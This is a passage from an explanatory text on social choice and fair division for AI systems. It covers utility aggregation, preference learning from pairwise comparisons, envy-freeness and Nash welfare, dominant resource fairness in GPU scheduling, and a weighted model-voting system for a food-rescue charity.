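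The product also still involves some comparison between people. It treats a doubling for one user as exactly making up for a halving for another, and someone has to defend that exchange rate even though nobody has to measure it. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) draws a similar distinction. It accepts that the old claim that social choice requires interpersonal comparisons of welfare is false when read narrowly, but argues that a broader reading fits the field's results.

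All these rules are *welfarist*, meaning that they rank outcomes only by users' utilities. If the company has promised Service 50 GPUs, the promise counts only to the extent that breaking it makes someone worse off. Blackorby and Bossert defend this by arguing that a change which benefits nobody is an empty gesture. Many schedulers nevertheless give direct weight to promised shares and past use, which a welfarist rule cannot do.

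### Ratings that a system rescales or pools

Developers often normalise mismatched scales, for example by setting each user's worst option to 0 and best to 1. Training's scores for schedules A, B and C then become 1, 0.17 and 0. Service's become 0, 1 and 0.79, and Experiments' become 0.88, 0 and 1. The totals are about 1.88 for A, 1.17 for B and 1.79 for C, so A wins.

But if a fault makes schedule B impossible and the system normalises again, C now beats A by 2 to 1. Each team gives 1 to its preferred schedule and 0 to the other, which is a majority vote. Normalising has made the choice between A and C depend on whether B is available, even though B would not have won. The Borda rule fails independence in the same way.

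Normalising also assumes that the distance from worst to best is equally important for every user. That assumption is false if Service would lose customers under its worst schedule while Experiments would only wait a day. Pooling the raw ratings is no safer, because it gives a user who rates options from 0 to 10 five times as much influence as one who feels the same way but uses only the range from 6 to 8. Inferring strength of preference from users' messages has the same problem, since some people write more emphatically than others.

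Either way, the system compares users, and its developers should be able to say why the comparison is reasonable. They could defend normalising as a way to give users equal influence, much like one person, one vote, without claiming that it measures welfare. Where possible, it may be better to use a quantity with a common unit, such as meals served or hours of delay. Whether an hour's delay harms one team more than another would remain an open question, but at least it would be explicit.

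### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

One famous argument for adding utilities starts from preferences over gambles. The economist John Harsanyi published his *aggregation theorem* in 1955. For the cluster, its premises are:

- Each team ranks lotteries over schedules by *expected utility*, the average of the schedules' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
- The company's collective ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility.
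- If every team is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the company.

Training values A at 100, B at 25 and C at 10, so B lies one sixth of the way from C to A. Under the first premise, this means that Training would be indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a one-in-six chance of A and a five-in-six chance of C.

Under the theorem's premises, the company's utility must be a weighted sum of the teams' utilities, plus a constant. By the third premise, the company's value for a lottery depends only on the three teams' expected utilities. In a coin toss between A and C, each team's expected utility is halfway between its values for A and C, which gives 55, 42.5 and 95. The company's value for the toss must also be halfway between its values for A and C. The same holds for every other lottery, so averaging the teams' utilities always averages the company's. A function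 with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant. A stronger Pareto condition, which favours any lottery that is better for someone and worse for no one, ensures that the weights can all be positive.

The result is striking because none of the premises involves adding utilities. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights. If we divide Training's utilities by four and multiply its weight by four, the company's preferences stay the same. So "equal weights" has no meaning until someone chooses units that are comparable between teams, and the theorem provides no way to choose them.

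Sen's deeper objection is that the numbers may not measure well-being at all. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) restates this as the claim that expected utility theory is ordinal, whereas utilitarianism needs cardinal utility. Suppose we could measure well-being directly and, because people are cautious, each person's utility for gambles was the square root of their well-being. One option gives two people well-being of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. The first has more total well-being, 100 against 72. But the utilities sum to 10 for the first and 12 for the second, so Harsanyi's sum picks the second. On this view, Harsanyi has shown that the collective preference adds up individual utilities, but not that those utilities measure how well off people are.

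Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that "well-being" has no precise quantitative meaning of its own, so there is no independent scale for the utilities to misrepresent. Her reply is strongest when well-being is as vague as it usually is in philosophy. A food bank that cares about meals or malnutrition does have an independent scale, and a pantry's attitude to risk can distort comparisons on it.

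In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the second premise leaves no room for fair chances. Suppose Ana and Ben have equally good claims to one meeting slot, so the company values giving it to Ana as much as giving it to Ben. Under expected utility, a coin toss between them is worth exactly as much as giving the slot directly to either one, although many people would consider the toss fairer. Defenders of the premise can answer that Ana and Ben also value fair treatment, but then a system would need their utilities for procedures as well as for slots.

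Finally, the theorem assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities. Two teams might both want to bet GPUs on whether a product will launch by June, because each is sure it will win. Their agreement is a poor reason for the company to approve the bet, since at least one team is overconfident.

### What rankings can cost

Since strength of preference is hard to compare, designers might collect only rankings. *Distortion* measures how much total utility this could lose. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total utility to that of the option the rule picks, across all utilities consistent with the users' answers.

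Suppose 100 users choose between options P and Q. Of these, 51 value P at 0.51 and Q at 0.49, while the other 49 value Q at 1 and P at 0. A majority vote picks P by 51 to 49. The total utility of P is 51 × 0.51 = 26.01, and that of Q is 51 × 0.49 + 49 = 73.99, about 2.8 times as much.

Given the ballots alone, P is still the safer choice. The same votes could come from 51 users who value only P and 49 who barely prefer Q, and choosing Q would then give up a little more than two thirds of the available welfare. The ballots don't show each user's stake, which is the difference between their values for the two options. If votes were weighted by stake, the option with the larger total welfare would always win. In the original example, P would have 51 × 0.02 = 1.02 votes and Q would have 49.

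Distortion also depends on an assumption about how users compare. In the example, each user's two values add up to 1. If the values only have to lie between 0 and 1, the convention Halpern and colleagues use, the majority might value P at 0.02 and Q at 0.01. The totals are then 1.02 for P and 49.51 for Q, so the majority vote picks P even though it provides about one forty-ninth of Q's welfare. Without some limit on how much users can differ in how strongly they feel overall, rankings alone guarantee very little. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the measure to language models trained on human comparisons.

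### Why one answer per person is not enough

People who give feedback on AI systems usually say which of two outputs they prefer, and each person may answer only once or twice. On Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two AI models, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. Aiyer and Shao (2026) cite these figures in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, where they study what can be learned from such data.

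They assume, as most work on reward models does, that people sometimes choose the option they value less, and do so more often when the difference is small. A user who values P more than Q by L picks P with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βL)), where β measures how closely answers follow utilities. With β = 5, the two invented populations below give the same result in a survey that asks each person once.

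| Population | How often P wins | Option with higher average utility | How often one person gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone values P more, by 0.06 | 57% | P | 51% |
| 70% value P more, by 0.3; 30% value Q more, by 1 | 57% | Q | 79% |

A larger survey would not help, because it would only measure the 57 per cent more precisely. The intense minority in the second population already picks Q more than 99 per cent of the time, so its choices have almost no room to show that it cares more. According to Halpern and colleagues, this problem arises whenever the probability of choosing an option does not rise in a straight line with the difference in utility. *The Sign Estimator* describes how, in practice, the standard way of pooling comparisons can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

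Asking the same person again separates the two populations, as the last column shows, because people who are close to indifferent often change their answer, while people with strong preferences rarely do. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed to rank options by average utility grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options. A more obvious method, which estimates each person's utilities within fixed limits and averages them, needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions. If the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, log(1/Δ) doubles but 1/Δ² grows a hundredfold. Aiyer and Shao also give a randomised method that needs only a constant number of answers per person on average, though occasionally more.

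These results require β to be known and the same for everyone, which is itself an interpersonal comparison. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that doubling every utility and halving the accuracy of the answers leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, so a team that answers consistently may care a great deal or may just be careful. The theory also treats repeated answers as independent, but people often remember their earlier answers.

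### Richer questions

Asking different people about different pairs of options can reveal more than asking everyone the same question, if preferences have enough structure. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each option by a list of features and models a user's utility as a weighted sum of them. A food parcel's features might be how fresh the food is and how often it arrives. If the system asks each user to compare one pair of options, with the difference between their features pointing in a random direction, the answers are enough to work out the average user's weights, which are all the system needs to find the option with the highest total utility.

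This is consistent with the example of the two populations because Ge and colleagues make additional assumptions. They scale every user's list of weights to the same overall length, which rules out an intense minority like the one in that example. They also assume that utilities are linear in the features and that, for any direction, the system can find a pair of options that differ in that direction.

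Even then, asking each user one question does not show how unequal the outcomes would be. Suppose half the users want fresh food and the other half want tinned food just as strongly. Every question splits the users evenly, as it would if they were instead divided over how often parcels arrive. In both cases all options have the same total utility. But a mixed parcel is a good compromise in the first case and irrelevant in the second, so a system designed to avoid inequality has to distinguish the two. Asking each user two questions makes this possible, because in the first case the same people choose fresh food both times. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per user are enough to recover the whole distribution of users' weights. A single question about whether the user *strongly* prefers one option also works, for almost any threshold, provided that "strongly" means the same difference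 in utility to everyone.

Another approach is to ask people for their favourite of three options. Imagine a large group choosing among Monday at 9:00, Monday at 9:30 and Friday afternoon, and suppose the group splits evenly between any two of them. If people who like one Monday slot nearly always like the other, about half the group will pick Friday as the best of the three. If opinions on the three slots are unrelated and vary equally, only a third will. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that comparisons of pairs cannot reveal such correlations in a standard model, where utilities follow a joint normal distribution across the population. Best-of-three answers identify both the averages and the correlations, provided the zero and the overall scale are set by convention.

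Questionnaires can also let people say they have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when an even split reflects lasting differences between people and when it hides indifference because the form forced everyone to choose. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, likewise argue that comparisons of two options are too limited when the people giving feedback differ. Halpern and colleagues add that response time can indicate how strongly someone feels, although a slow answer may also come from a slow reader.

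None of these choices can reveal the zero point that the product rule needs or the utility levels that the minimum rule compares, because adding the same amount to a person's utility for every option leaves all of their choices unchanged, whether they pick from two options or three. A system that uses either rule has to get this information elsewhere, for example from a judgment about what each user could manage with no allocation.

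## Fair shares when each user receives a part

When teams receive separate shares of the GPUs, the scheduler can guarantee each team a minimum. It can always give each team 30 of the 90 GPUs, so it can promise every team a share worth at least as much to that team as 30 GPUs, and then look for something better. It judges each share by the values of the team that receives it, so it never has to decide whether a point for Training equals a point for Service. No rule can promise each team a suitable day for cluster maintenance, because all teams get the same day and it may be the worst one for some of them.

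All users can often do better than an equal split, because they value things differently. Suppose two pantries share ten crates of fresh food and ten of tinned food. The first values a fresh crate at 3 and a tinned crate at 1, and the second does the reverse. An equal split gives each pantry five crates of each kind, worth 20 to it. If the first takes all the fresh food and the second all the tinned food, each gets food it values at 30.

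These guarantees rely on the usual assumption that users care only about their own shares. If Training mainly wanted a rival team to have few GPUs, being guaranteed 30 of its own would do little to satisfy it.

### Four tests of an allocation

Most of the theory assumes *additive* values, which means that a share is worth the sum of what its items are worth separately. For n users with equal claims, there are four main tests:

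- *Proportionality.* Each user values their own share at no less than 1/n of their value for everything.
- *Envy-freeness.* No user prefers another user's share to their own.
- *Envy-freeness up to one item (EF1).* A user may prefer someone else's share, but taking one item out of that share would end the envy.
- *Maximin share.* Imagine that a user divides all the items into n bundles and receives the worst one. Their maximin share is the most they could guarantee themselves in this way, and the allocation must give them at least that much.

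*Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) credits the economist Eric Budish with formally defining the last two in 2011. "Envy" here means only a comparison of values, not a feeling of resentment.

An envy-free allocation that leaves nothing over is also proportional. If a user values none of the n shares above their own, that share must be worth at least the average to them, which is 1/n of the total. A proportional allocation also gives everyone their maximin share, because the worst of n bundles can't be worth more than the average. Envy-freeness also implies EF1. With two users, proportionality implies envy-freeness, since a user who holds at least half the value leaves at most half for the other.

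With three users, a proportional allocation can fail even EF1. Suppose Ana and Ben want only hours on a machine, and Cleo wants only a meeting room. Ana gets two of the six available hours, Ben gets four and Cleo gets the room. Ana has exactly a third of what she values, but if Ben lost an hour, he would still have three hours and she would have two.

Some of these links do not hold when values are not additive. An equal split of the 90 GPUs is envy-free because all three shares are identical. But 30 GPUs are worth only 25 to Training and the whole cluster is worth at least 100, so Training gets less than a third of the cluster's value to it.

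### An item that both users need

Indivisible items can make envy unavoidable. Suppose two users divide three items, which user 1 values at 8, 1 and 1, and user 2 values at 6, 3 and 1. Whoever doesn't get item 1 envies the other, because the remaining two items together are worth only 2 to user 1 and 4 to user 2. No allocation is therefore envy-free.

The table lists the six allocations in which each user gets at least one item. The maximin shares are 2 for user 1 and 4 for user 2, because neither user has a better split than item 1 in one bundle and the remaining two items in the other.

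| User 1 gets | User 2 gets | Values | Product | EF1 | Both get their maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 8 and 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 9 and 3 | 27 | Yes | No |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 9 and 1 | 9 | No | No |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 2 and 6 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1 and 9 | 9 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1 and 7 | 7 | Yes | No |

The product is largest, at 32, when user 1 gets item 1 and user 2 gets the rest. User 2 envies user 1, but wouldn't if item 1 were removed, because user 1 would then have nothing, so the allocation is EF1.

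EF1 is a weak test when one item matters much more than the others. Five of the six allocations pass it, including one that leaves user 1 with a tenth of the value. Amanatidis and colleagues make the same point using a house or an expensive car, which can be ignored under EF1 when judging envy. The maximin test rules out three of the five allocations that pass EF1, but either user can still receive item 1. Choosing the allocation with the highest product of the two users' values gives item 1 to user 1, who would lose proportionally more by going without it.

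### Maximising the product

The example illustrates a general theorem. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved that if values are additive and never negative, any allocation that maximises Nash welfare, the product of the users' values, is both EF1 and Pareto efficient. If there are so few items that somebody must get nothing, every product is zero. In that case, the rule first maximises the number of users with a positive value, then maximises the product of those users' values.

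An allocation that maximizes the product is Pareto efficient, since a change that helped someone and hurt no one would raise the product. It is also EF1. If Ana would still envy Ben whichever single item he lost, moving a well-chosen item from Ben to Ana would raise the product, so the allocation couldn't have maximized it. For example, suppose Ana's share is worth 10 to her, and Ben has four items that are worth 4 each to her. At least one of the four provides no more than a quarter of Ben's own value. Giving that item to Ana raises her value by 40 per cent and lowers Ben's by at most 25 per cent, which multiplies the product by at least 1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05.

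In general, the item to move from Ben to Ana is the one with the lowest ratio of Ben's value to Ana's. Let a be Ana's value for her own share and x her value for that item. She would still envy Ben if the item were removed from his share, so she values his full share at more than a + x, and the item makes up less than x/(a + x) of its value to her. Because the item has the lowest ratio, it makes up no larger a fraction of the share's value to Ben. Moving it multiplies Ana's value by (a + x)/a and leaves Ben with more than a/(a + x) of his. The two factors multiply to more than 1.

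No other rule that maximises a function of users' utilities offers this guarantee. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, prove that this remains true even if the test ignores any fixed number of items instead of one, provided the function is continuous and rises with each user's utility. The sum and the minimum fail even when all the items are identical. Suppose two users divide 11 such items, and the first reports a value of 10 for each while the second reports 1. The sum is highest when the first user gets everything. The minimum is highest when the first gets one item and the second gets ten, which gives both a value of 10. The product is highest when the items are split five and six, whatever units each user reports in.

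The theorem does not cover the choice between schedules A, B and C, because Training's values are not additive and the system can't move GPUs one at a time. C has the largest product of the three, but it gives Training 10 GPUs, worth 10, and Service 30, which would be worth 25 to Training. Taking one GPU away from Service would hardly reduce Training's envy. If the system could split the cluster freely, giving each user 30 GPUs would produce 25 × 80 × 90 = 180,000, more than twice the product of C.

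Maximising the product is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) gives a different method that quickly finds an EF1 and Pareto-efficient allocation when the values are bounded. Small cases are manageable, and Spliddit, a website that helped people divide belongings, used the product rule. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) uses the rule as a benchmark, and the language models it tested did far worse on EF1. The product rule's allocations reached, on average, 86 per cent of the highest possible total value. The most envious user's share was worth, on average, 67 per cent of the value they saw in someone else's, so EF1 can leave a lot of envy in practice.

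Stronger fairness guarantees are possible when resources can be divided. Shah and Micha (2024), in *Fairness in AI/ML via Social Choice*, cite Hal Varian's 1974 result that no user envies another's share under the allocation that maximizes the product of users' values, provided those values are additive and proportional to the amount received. Under this allocation, no group of users could do better by leaving with its proportional part of the resources.

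For indivisible items, theorists have looked for guarantees stronger than EF1. With three or more users, giving everyone their full maximin share is sometimes impossible. Feige and Grinberg (2026), in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*, report that everyone can always get at least seven ninths of it, and prove that the achievable fraction approaches one as the number of users grows. Another test, EFX, requires envy to disappear no matter which item is removed from the envied share, even the least valuable. Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation*, note that such allocations always exist for three users with additive values. *EFX Need Not Exist*, also from 2026, gives a counterexample with three users and eight items whose values are not additive.

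### Taking turns, drawing lots and trading chances

A system can achieve EF1 without asking users to rate items numerically. In *round robin*, users take turns in a fixed order, each picking their favourite remaining item, until nothing is left. If Ana picks before Ben, she never envies him, because she chooses before him in every round. Ben may envy Ana, but he wouldn't if her first pick were ignored, because he would then choose before her in every round.

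Round robin is simple, but it ignores strength of preference. In the three-item example, if user 1 goes first, user 2 gets only item 2, which they value at 3, less than their maximin share of 4. The procedure can also be wasteful. If user 2 goes first and takes item 1, user 1 is indifferent between the other two items. If user 1 then picks item 2, user 1 gets a value of 1 and user 2 gets 7. Swapping items 2 and 3 would raise user 2's value to 9 and leave user 1's unchanged.

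When each user needs exactly one item, round robin becomes serial dictatorship. *Random serial dictatorship* draws the order by lot, so no user has an advantage before the draw. Users only have to name their favourite remaining item at their turn, and they have no reason to misstate it.

The resulting assignment is Pareto efficient, provided users are never indifferent. Before the draw, however, everyone's chances can be worse than they need to be. Suppose three colleagues all rank the slots 9:00, 11:00, 16:00, with these values:

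| | 9:00 | 11:00 | 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Cleo | 100 | 80 | 0 |

Random serial dictatorship gives each user a one-in-three chance of each slot, which is worth 40 to Ana, 40 to Ben and 60 to Cleo. All three would prefer to give Cleo 11:00 for certain and toss a coin between Ana and Ben for 9:00. That is worth 50 to Ana, 50 to Ben and 80 to Cleo. The system can't identify this improvement from rankings alone, because all three users rank the slots in the same order.

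The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a market that assigns indivisible items by lottery. Amanatidis and colleagues cite their 1979 paper as an early use of randomisation to make the allocation of such items fair in expectation. Everyone receives the same budget of artificial money, say 100 points, and spends it on chances of getting each item. Each person's chances must add up to one. The system looks for prices at which people want to buy exactly the chances available, then randomly draws an assignment that gives each person the chances they bought.

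In this example, 9:00 costs 200 points, 11:00 costs 100 and 16:00 is free. Ana and Ben each buy a 50% chance of 9:00 and get 16:00 otherwise. Cleo could do the same, but she prefers to spend her 100 points on 11:00. Nobody envies anyone else's chances, because everyone has the same budget and could have bought them. At suitable prices, no other set of chances would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

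The market requires users to report how strong their preferences are, but each user can use their own scale, so multiplying all of Cleo's values by ten would not change what she buys. Reporting these strengths is more demanding than picking a favourite, and users can sometimes gain by misreporting, which they cannot do under random serial dictatorship.

### Processors, memory and dominant shares

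For a single divisible resource such as processor time, schedulers commonly use *max-min fairness*. They divide the resource equally, except that a user who wants less than an equal share gets only what they want, and the others split the rest. If Service wants 20 of the 90 GPUs, Training and Experiments get 35 each.

Most jobs need several resources at once, in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends max-min fairness to this case. A user's *dominant share* is the largest fraction they use of any resource's total supply, and that resource is their *dominant resource*. The rule equalises dominant shares and makes them as large as possible.

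Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of the second user's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB. Each of the first user's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is that user's dominant resource. Each of the second user's tasks takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so the second user's dominant resource is processors.

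A scheduler can apply the rule by always giving the next task to the user with the smaller dominant share:

| Step | Task goes to | First user's share | Second user's share | Processors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First user | 2/9 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | Second user | 2/9 | 1/3 | 5 |
| 3 | First user | 4/9 | 1/3 | 4 |
| 4 | Second user | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 5 | First user | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The first user runs three tasks and the second runs two, which gives each user a dominant share of two thirds. These tasks use all the processors and leave 4 GB of memory unused.

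Lou and Luo (2026), in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, list the rule's four main properties:

- *Sharing incentive.* Every user does at least as well as with an equal part of every resource. Half the cluster would let the first user run 2.25 tasks and the second 1.5, if tasks can run in part.
- *Envy-freeness.* With the second user's 6 processors and 2 GB, the first could run only half a task. With the first user's 3 processors and 12 GB, the second could run only one.
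- *Pareto efficiency.* Nobody could run more without someone else running less.
- *Strategyproofness.* No user can gain by misstating what their tasks need.

A more obvious rule would add up the fractions of all resources that each user holds and equalise the totals. Ghodsi and colleagues show that this can leave a user worse off than splitting the cluster equally. In a cluster with 70 processors and 70 GB of memory, one user's tasks might each need 2 processors and 2 GB, and another's 1 processor and 2 GB. Equalising the totals would give the first user 43 per cent of each resource, compared with 50 per cent under an equal split.

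They also compare their rule with a market where users start with equal parts of every resource and trade. In the cluster with 9 processors, the market uses all of both resources, but the first user's dominant share rises to 91 per cent and the second's falls to 55 per cent. The users run about 4.1 and 1.6 tasks, and no other allocation gives a larger product of the two numbers. The market's allocation is less equal than their rule's, and the market is not strategyproof.

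Dominant resource fairness can produce low total utility. Suppose one user needs almost only processors, another needs almost only memory, and 98 others need both equally. The rule gives everyone a dominant share of about 1/99, so the shares add up to about 1.01. Giving the whole cluster to the first two would raise the total to almost 2 but leave the other 98 with nothing.

Lou and Luo report that the loss can reach a factor of m when there are m types of resource. No rule that satisfies even one of sharing incentive, envy-freeness and strategyproofness can guarantee a smaller loss. They argue that it is fairer to compare a rule with the best allocation that satisfies sharing incentive and envy-freeness. For two types of resource, they give a rule with all four properties whose shortfall on that measure shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows. For three or more, they prove that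 no strategyproof deterministic rule that satisfies sharing incentive can improve on the factor of m.

All this assumes that users need resources in fixed proportions, so that extra memory is useless without extra processors. The assumption suits a long queue of similar jobs. It fails for a job that can use less memory by taking more processor time. Equal shares also work poorly for large jobs, as when Training gets 30 GPUs.

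### Users of shared clusters and language-model servers

Operators often avoid these problems by giving each team a fixed quota. *DeepShare* (2026) notes that quotas are predictable but make it hard for one team to use capacity that another has left idle. A scheduler without quotas can raise efficiency but needs another way to keep one user's jobs from crowding out everyone else's.

In *FAIR-Compute*, a report on research computing in the United Kingdom, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) generated a busy workload from the records of an American university cluster and simulated running it under several rules. They measured unfairness as the gap in *slowdown* between the worst- and best-treated accounts. Slowdown is the time from submitting a job to its completion, divided by the time it spends running. For example, a five-minute job that waits eight hours has a slowdown of 97.

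| Rule | Hardware in use | Average wait | Gap between accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 75.5% | 113 minutes | 102 |
| Priority by job size | 73.7% | 81 minutes | 17 |

First come, first served produced a gap six times as large as the alternative did, and the alternative used only slightly less of the hardware. In another experiment, none of the priority-weight settings tested was best on every measure. The settings with the smallest gap between accounts seem a poor trade, because they narrowed it by only about 2 per cent compared with a balanced alternative and raised average slowdown from 8.2 to 13.3.

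Servers that run language models for many customers also raise the question of what to equalise. A server first processes the customer's prompt and then generates the answer one token (a piece of text) at a time, and the two stages strain the hardware differently. VTC, an earlier scheduler, tracks how many tokens each customer has received, but two customers with equal counts may have waited for very different lengths of time.

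*Equinox* (2025) keeps two counters instead. One combines a customer's weighted token count with the delay they experience. The other tracks how well the work uses the GPUs. A separate model predicts these figures because they aren't known until a request has run. In tests that included records of real traffic, Equinox achieved up to 1.3 times the throughput of VTC, cut the wait for the first token by 60 per cent and scored 13 per cent higher on fairness. It kept the GPUs 94 per cent busy. The shorter wait clearly benefits customers. The fairness score is harder to interpret, because it depends on how the designers defined fairness, and the second counter serves the operator rather than any customer.

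Designers can also train a system to allocate fairly. *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand*, a 2026 paper, trains an allocator with penalties for leaving users envious or worse off than under an equal split. A penalty discourages unfair allocations without ruling them out, so users lose the guarantee they would have under a rule such as dominant resource fairness. Unfairness on one day may matter less if the system can make up for it later, as when labs share a cluster over many months.

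### Need, merit and prior claims

The four tests assume that everyone has an equal claim. Designers can relax this assumption by giving users weights. With weights of 1 and 2, max-min fairness gives one user a third of a resource and the other two thirds. Users' preferences don't determine the weights, so designers need another basis for setting them.

The operators, funders and officials whom Zachariadis and colleagues consulted disagreed about what a fair allocation of computing would be. Some appealed to scientific merit and others to funding contributions, equal access or national priorities. The evidence comes from seven organisations and a survey with only ten responses, which is enough to show that people who run such systems disagree, but not how common each view is.

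*Merit* is usually judged separately from scheduling. DiRAC, a British computing service for physics and astronomy, has reviewers assess the scientific merit of each application and, independently, whether it needs the computing time. Successful projects receive credits that expire each quarter if unused. The scheduler then only has to allocate time according to the credits. This leaves the judgment of merit to people who can explain it, but such reviews take months across the services studied and, according to operators, use 60 to 100 hours of staff time.

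*Need* is hard to see in users' reported values. Suppose two pantries divide 10 crates of the same food. If one reports ten times the value per crate because its shelves are empty, maximizing the product of their values still gives each pantry five crates. This protects against exaggeration but also hides real urgency. Han and colleagues therefore place need and merit outside the standard fairness tests.

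A designer can account for need by counting what each pantry already has. If the first has 6 crates in stock and the second has none, the product of their final stocks is largest when the first gets 2 of the 10 new crates and the second gets 8, which leaves both with 8. The first pantry then envies the second's delivery, so a system that required envy-freeness would have to reject this allocation. For a food bank, that would be a good reason to drop the test or to apply it to final stocks instead of deliveries.

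*Prior entitlement* also conflicts with equal treatment. *Online Fair Division with Upgrade Recourse*, another 2026 paper, considers teams that share a growing pool of AI processors and requires every reassignment to preserve the value each team already receives. Suppose the company's cluster once had 60 GPUs, with 50 held by Training and 5 by each of the other two teams, and the company then buys 30 more. If Training keeps its 50, the most equal division is 50, 20 and 20. Removing all envy would mean taking 20 GPUs from Training.

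Training's claim to its 50 GPUs is strong if the company promised them and Training started a long run on the strength of that promise, since losing them would waste the work already done. The claim is much weaker if Training has them only because it asked first. The values in the table would be the same in both cases, so the system would need a record of what the company promised and why.

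## Learning what people prefer, then ranking new cases

How much a pantry values its own deliveries doesn't show whether another pantry needs the food more. A system can account for need by asking people which recipient should get a donation. Their answers express "nosy" preferences, which the designer wants here. But a food charity may have to distribute a hundred donations a day among hundreds of recipients, and nobody can rank all the recipients each time. The system has to learn from a limited number of answers and then predict how people would rank the recipients for a new donation.

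A learned system can rank new cases by modeling each person separately and combining the models' rankings with a voting rule, or by training one reward model on everyone's pooled answers. Somebody has to choose the voting rule and decide how much each person's vote counts in the first approach, whereas in the second, the fitting procedure and the available answers determine how preferences are combined and how much each person's count.

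### A vote among models at a food charity

Procaccia's lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026) calls the design with separate models *virtual democracy*. One of its most detailed trials involved 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call the charity when they have food that will soon expire. A dispatcher chooses a non-profit to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year working with the charity on a system that recommends recipients, and they describe the work in *WeBuildAI* (2019).

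The charity wanted help partly because a dispatcher could face more than 100 donations on a busy day. It also wanted to spread the food more evenly, since 20 per cent of recipients were getting 70 per cent of the donations. Nobody had planned this imbalance, but dispatchers often chose organisations that were convenient or that they remembered from recent deliveries. Always choosing the nearest recipient would save volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods would tend to get less food.

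The project started with 23 participants: 3 employees, 8 people from recipient organisations, 6 volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and 6 donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients' descriptions could include travel time, the number of clients, the neighbourhood's income, poverty rate and access to healthy food, the type of donation, and how recently and how often the recipient had received food. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because participants might use them to guess the clients' race, gender or age.

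The researchers then fitted a linear *random utility model* to each participant's answers. In such a model, an option's average utility to a person is a weighted sum of its features, and the utility the person acts on at any moment varies randomly around that average. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the person's answers most probable.

For example, suppose a volunteer's weights are 2 for poverty, 1 for time since the last donation and −1 for travel time, with each feature on a scale from 0 to 1. A shelter with values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 has an average utility of 1 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. A pantry with values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 has an average utility of 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5. With the amount of random variation that Procaccia assumes, she would choose the shelter about 66 per cent of the time. Her model ranks the shelter above the pantry, and the vote uses only that order,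 not the size of the difference.

Participants could also write their own rule by assigning points to each feature. Fifteen did so and then compared their rule with their learned model, without being told which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. Fourteen people answered 50 new questions, and the learned models predicted an average of 83 per cent of their answers, compared with 78 per cent for the written rules. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56 to 94 per cent.

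The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule over a learned model, even though the rule predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the model predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should come from principles, not from case-by-case choices. This view is reasonable because a model that accurately reproduces someone's answers also reproduces their mistakes.

### How much each vote counts

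When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks every eligible recipient, and the system adds up the Borda points. All but one participant thought a person's voting power should depend on their role. The researchers averaged the weights that participants proposed for each group, then divided each group's weight equally among its members.

| Group | Participants | Group's share of the vote | Each participant's share |
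|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

An employee therefore had about five times as much influence as someone from a recipient organisation. Participants justified the weights mainly by what each group knew. Employees see the whole operation, while donors' involvement ends when the food leaves their doors, and donors themselves thought they should have little say. If the weights had reflected what people stood to gain or lose, recipient organisations would have had a strong claim to more than 24 per cent.

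Setting weights by group prevents a group from gaining power by recruiting more members. If 80 recipient organisations had joined instead of 8, they would still have had 24 per cent of the vote between them. With a pooled score, a group that supplies more comparisons has more influence unless the developers correct for the difference.

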